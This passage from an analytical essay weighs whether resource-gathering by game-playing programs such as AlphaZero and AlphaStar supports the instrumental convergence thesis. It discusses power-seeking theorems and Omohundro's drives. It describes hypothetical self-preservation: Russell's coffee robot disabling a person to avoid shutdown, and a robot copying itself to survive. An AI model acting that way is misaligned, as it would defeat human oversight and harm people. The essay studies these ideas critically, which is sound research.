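The opponent would matter as much as the goal. An agent whose only goal is survival needs soldiers, and therefore land, if a superhuman opponent attacks it, but it needs neither if its opponent never moves. Each copy should therefore play against both kinds of opponent. If the agent with the survival goal takes land only when it faces the attacker, it is expanding because of the threat and not because of the goal alone.

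## The objection that control is part of winning, and the replies

Until someone trains a strong agent for several different goals in one game, the dispute depends on how to interpret programs that had only one goal. A skeptic could set out the case against them in five steps:

1. The rules of these games make it necessary to control resources in order to win.
2. The designers trained their programs to win.
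3. A program that gathers resources is therefore just showing skill at winning.
4. Skill at winning a game is poor evidence of what agents with unrelated goals would do.
5. The programs' play is therefore poor evidence for instrumental convergence.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument. The closest is the objection to Civilization IV in *Instrumental convergence bounty*. The person offering the bounty wanted a task like duplicating a strawberry, which an AI system could do on a modest budget. The result would qualify if the system took over the world to do it. Another participant answered that duplicating a strawberry would also take resources for research and equipment, and that gathering them is already a standard example of instrumental convergence. This participant compared demanding world conquest to asking to see a car but accepting only a red 2005 Toyota Camry.

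They disagreed about how much an agent has to take before it counts as an example. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) borrows an even stricter definition from Joseph Carlsmith, which counts only power that a system gains or keeps in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives. AlphaStar's bases don't meet this definition, since DeepMind wanted it to win and bases help it do so. The maze agent that chased useless keys comes closer, though spare keys gave it no power. But the convergence thesis also covers resources that designers expect an agent to gather, so the games are still relevant to it.

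### How the objection fares in each game

The table sorts the main cases by how the resource relates to victory.

| Resource and program | Part of the result or score? | Rewarded along the way? | Also a means to winning? | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go territory, AlphaGo | Yes | No | Yes, a larger lead can be safer | 30 million expert moves at the start |
| Supply centers, CICERO | Yes | No | Yes, they support units | Human games influenced its values and planning |
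| Supply centers, DORA | Yes | No | Yes, they support units | None |
| Gold, OpenAI Five | No | Yes | Yes, it buys items | Only to vary the items its script bought |
| Minerals, later AlphaStar | No | No | Yes, they buy workers, soldiers and bases | 971,000 games, and a KL penalty throughout training |
| Material, AlphaZero | No | No | Yes, it helps force checkmate | None |
| Land, 2026 Generals.io agent | No | No | Yes, it produces soldiers | None |

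The objection is strongest for territory in Go and supply centers in Diplomacy, because a program that plays for the result or the score is already playing for them. This applies even to DORA, which learned to capture centers without imitating human play.

The argument needs a different second step for gold in Dota 2. OpenAI rewarded its agents for collecting gold as well as for winning, so the gold they collected mostly shows that the training worked. A skeptic therefore doesn't have to claim that gold is necessary for winning. This reasoning doesn't apply to the agents that OpenAI rewarded only for winning, but nobody reported how much gold those agents collected.

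The objection is weakest for minerals and chess material. Its first step is false there if "necessary" means that a player can't win without controlling more. AlphaZero won games in which it was two pawns behind. Some early agents in AlphaStar's league relied on building turrets beside the enemy's base, a surprise attack that needs only a small economy. The skeptic can say only that having more minerals or material usually helps.

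A skeptic can still attribute AlphaStar's behavior to the human games it trained on. Hadshar raises a similar doubt about language models that express a wish for power, since they may only be repeating the kind of text they trained on. This explanation doesn't work for AlphaZero, which trained without human games. The 2026 Generals.io agent would be an equally good case, and closer to what people mean by territory, if someone measured how much land it held.

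### Instrumental, but is it convergent?

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that the objection concedes half of the thesis. A resource that helps an agent reach its goal has instrumental value, and "it was only trying to win" explains that value without counting against it. One participant in the bounty discussion similarly argued that instrumental convergence ought to be ordinary and unsurprising, so the obvious test is to train an agent on any game that has a currency and see whether it collects the currency.

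This reply is correct that AlphaZero's treatment of material is clearly instrumental, since it learned to treat material as a means to winning without being told to. But a means is convergent only if it serves many different goals, and AlphaZero was trained to pursue only one.

Thorstad calls the claim that certain means would help with many goals Goal Realization, and the claim that many agents will pursue those means Goal Pursuit. Chess offers some evidence about whether agents come to pursue what would help them. An extra rook would have helped AlphaZero win from the start of training, but it pursued rooks only after learning to do so. The weak agents that played full games of StarCraft in 2017 never learned to pursue minerals. So training can teach an agent to pursue a useful resource, but it doesn't always.

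However, we can't use AlphaZero to answer Thorstad's objection that agents care about other things too, because its only goal was to win. Capturing a queen broke no promise and harmed nothing that its reward counted. Games are therefore an unusually easy setting for the convergence thesis, and success there is weak evidence about agents with mixed goals.

The bounty eventually went to a participant named Hastings for an example with a different goal. About eight years earlier, Hastings had modified the chess engine Stockfish to favor advancing its king up the board and, as far as Hastings remembered, had removed nearly everything else from its evaluation. When the engine searched only a few moves ahead, it advanced its king at once. When it searched deeper, it mostly attacked the other player first, which made the advance safer, and moved the king late in the game. It no longer tried to keep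 most of its material but still seemed to protect its queen.

Few published examples come closer to the kind of evidence that would support the thesis. The goal of walking a king up the board has little to do with winning, yet the deeper search led the engine to fight for control of the board. However, the engine still gave checkmate an infinite value, so it may have attacked because it was looking for checkmate. Another participant suggested removing that value. Someone could then run the engine at several search depths and count how many pieces it captures before its king starts up the board.

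### Agreement among several games

Defenders might also argue that the evidence is stronger because programs gather resources in five games with very different rules: StarCraft II, Dota 2, Diplomacy, chess and Go. But people designed all five as contests over something scarce, and people who want to discuss resource acquisition naturally pick games with resources in them and leave out puzzles such as crosswords, which have none.

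Such agreement is weak evidence for the convergence thesis. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a well-trained program gathers resources in this kind of game with probability 0.99 if the thesis is true and 0.97 if it is false, because gathering helps it win either way. Seeing one program gather then multiplies the odds in favor of the thesis by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Seeing this in five independent games multiplies the odds by about 1.11, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 52.5%.

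An agent trained for an unrelated goal could be far more informative. If one side expected it to gather resources with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, seeing it do so once would double the odds in favor of the first side and raise the confidence of someone who started at 50% to 67%. The number of games matters much less than whether the two sides expect different results.

In all five games, one player's gain is also another's loss. A chess player benefits from capturing an enemy rook even though they can't use it themselves. Most goals outside games aren't like this. Someone who wants to prove a theorem gains nothing when a stranger loses a house, so an agent with that goal would lack one of the main reasons game-playing programs have for taking things from others.

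*Instrumental convergence*, an online article, connects games with the world in a different way, by asking readers to imagine the real world as an extremely complicated game. At the start, a very capable player must choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any again. The article argues that we can be fairly confident the player would choose to gather more, even if we can't predict how it would do so.

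That seems right for most goals, but the choice is easy because the first option only keeps a possibility open. AlphaZero would presumably have kept its queen at the start of a game of self-capture chess, yet it gave up queens once it no longer needed them. The thought experiment is also persuasive because we imagine many possible goals for the player, not because of anything a game-playing program did.

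Tarsney identifies another way games may be unrepresentative. He concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A strong StarCraft program is often in a similar position within its game, since it wins by destroying all its opponent's buildings. If Tarsney is right, we should expect more acquisition from such a program than from an agent among many others of similar strength that it can't hope to dominate.

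Defenders of convergence would lose little by giving up the evidence from games. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and several said that experimental results were only a small part of their reasons for concern. One guessed that their reasons were 60% theory and 40% examples. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the evidence of AI systems seeking power was weak, while the theoretical case was fairly strong, partly because of mathematical proofs.

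### Theorems about many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best known of these proofs. The proofs keep the environment fixed and consider a whole range of goals, which none of the game-playing programs can do.

Suppose an agent can go left, to a place A where it must stay forever, or right, to a hub where it can choose between B and C and then stay there. A goal assigns a reward to each place, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Take any goal for which left is best, such as a reward of 1 at A and nothing elsewhere. Swapping the rewards of A and B gives a goal for which right is best. Every goal for which left is best has its own partner of this kind, so left can never be best for a majority of goals. Right is also best when C has the highest reward, so if the three places have different rewards, right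 is best in four of the six possible arrangements.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can obtain starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average is taken over many possible goals. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hub has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine places to choose from, the hub's power would be 9/10.

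The general theorems cover cases where the options in one direction include a copy of the options in the other. For any reward function, among the rearrangements of its rewards that favor one direction over the other, at least half favor the direction with more options. The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that always observes which state it is in and follows the best possible policy for its goal. The most widely applicable result also assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward.

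Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules but drop the score. If the player is about to run into a ghost, turning away is optimal under most reward functions, most of which look nothing like the real score. This is because death leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open.

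The move that leads to more power is not always the best one, though. In another small environment that Turner and colleagues built, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. The theorems are therefore more than a restatement of the definition of power, and they hold only in environments with the right structure.

AlphaZero and AlphaStar don't test these theorems. The theorems are about most reward functions, so they allow exceptions, and people trained each program on one reward, chosen to make the program win. Whether such a program gathers or ignores resources therefore neither confirms nor refutes them. The agents also don't meet the theorems' assumptions of perfect play in a finite, fully visible environment. StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide much of the map. Chess and Go are finite and fully visible, but no program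 is known to play them perfectly.

Gathering resources in these games may not count as seeking power in the sense of the theorems. Turner and colleagues remark that an agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it right away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Capturing a chess piece likewise permanently rules out every position in which that piece is still on the board. A player who captures a queen gains more control over the opponent but has fewer possible positions ahead, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal might do better to leave the queen alone.

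If a won game counts as a single final state, like "game over" in Pac-Man, and the agent could instead keep playing forever, then most reward functions would make it optimal to avoid winning. Programs trained to win aim for that final state, so in this respect they differ from most of the agents that the theorem covers.

Turner and colleagues prove results about staying alive and keeping options open. They only conjecture that optimal agents that look far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

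Later work relaxed the assumption of perfect play. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to any decision-making method that depends only on the expected value of outcomes, and to other methods that a designer can easily redirect toward a different outcome. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained agents, which should tend to seek power for most settings of their training reward, to the extent that they optimize it. Because the prediction is again about most settings, testing it would take many training runs with different rewards. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, offered only preliminary thoughts on a theory of convergence for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which he called the "unholy grail" of this research.

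In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reached a more specific list by imagining rational agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that they lean toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping the desires they have. AlphaGo gave up points in endgames to make a win more certain, which looks more like a preference for leaving less to chance than a desire for territory. But AlphaGo's reward already favored certainty, so its caution doesn't test Gallow's result, just as its captures don't test Turner's.

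### Acquisition without evolved drives

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador doubt the convergence thesis for another reason. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and doesn't supply the goal. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection favored those that did. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems lack these instincts because they never went through natural selection. They also pointed out that orangutans, though among the most intelligent animals, live largely alone, and that the females don't seek dominance. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly objects that the convergence thesis treats AI systems too much like living things.

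AlphaZero is a counterexample to the version of this argument on which an agent needs an evolved or built-in drive to gather resources or take them from an opponent. It has no evolutionary history and no instinct for collecting pieces, but it learned to capture them and protect its own.

Stuart Russell made the same point with a thought experiment in the online *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has no built-in drive to survive. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the person would switch the robot off 1% of the time and nothing else can go wrong, pressing the button raises the chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%, so the best policy is to press it.

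LeCun and Zador didn't deny that such a problem has this solution. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only foolish designers would leave terms that protect people out of the objective. Zador doubted that attacking people would usually be the best plan, because they could retaliate, and compared it to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638.

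The games do not refute these replies, and partly support them. AlphaZero gave up queens in games it was already winning, which fits LeCun's point that a robot sent for coffee would stop trying to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. DORA fought too many players at once and did worse against people than did programs that had learned to expect human reactions, which fits Zador's point about retaliation. None of these programs shows whether safeguards would hold, because designers had no reason to build safeguards into a war game.

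Someone might object that self-play is a kind of evolution. In AlphaStar's league, for example, the agents that were hardest to beat had more influence on what the others learned. In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry, a philosopher skeptical of AI takeover, quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". The league falls in between, since whole agents did compete, but they competed to win matches and didn't have to survive to leave offspring. AlphaZero fits Drexler's description more clearly, because its training adjusted a single network to predict results and moves.

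Natural selection could still make AI systems acquisitive if those that were good at gathering resources made more copies of themselves. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) observes that most people who imagine dominant AI systems appeal to instrumental convergence and pay surprisingly little attention to evolution. The game-playing programs provide no evidence either way about such selection, because none of them could use minerals or captured pieces to copy itself.

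### The chess robot and the chessboard

Stephen Omohundro's chess robot would seek things that no chess program in these experiments could obtain. It would seek computing power and money for tutors, and it would try to stay switched on because, Omohundro argues, it can't play chess when it is turned off. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that such a system might copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing any one would matter less.

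More computing power would let AlphaZero examine more positions and probably win more often, but it can only make chess moves, which can't get it more computing power. In Thorstad's terms, AlphaZero fits Goal Realization for computing power but can't show Goal Pursuit.

REINS's *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, turns this into an objection to Omohundro. Designers define a chess program's goal in terms of a search space, the set of possibilities the program can consider. The goal has no meaning outside that space, so the post concludes that a chess program can't begin to seek resources in the world, however much computing power it has. The post also questions whether programs have goals at all, but accepts talk of goals as a convenient way to describe programs.

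The objection is right about AlphaZero, but it doesn't apply to the robot Omohundro had in mind, which can act in the world and reason about what would happen if someone unplugged it. The post concedes this, saying that if people taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants, they shouldn't be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. REINS considers that example question-begging, since the designers gave the drone those options. But Omohundro's argument was about agents that have such options, and a program that played chess by typing commands into a computer would have some of them.

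The same point limits what skeptics can conclude from AlphaZero's harmlessness. Thorstad writes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that leading arguments for AI risk use convergence partly to show that useful goals for which power would not be valuable are hard to find. Winning at chess is not such a goal, because power outside the board would have been valuable for it too. AlphaZero pursued that goal at a superhuman level but never sought power outside the board, because it had no way to do so. Its designers would have to give it a wider range of actions to learn anything about its goal.

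Researchers could slightly widen the options in these games without danger. For example, they could train a chess program that may, before any move, give up a pawn for ten times as much search. A program rewarded only for winning should learn to make this trade in difficult positions, if the extra search is worth more than a pawn there, and to stop once the game is safely won. It would be a small version of Omohundro's robot, seeking computing power to play better chess, with winning still its only goal.
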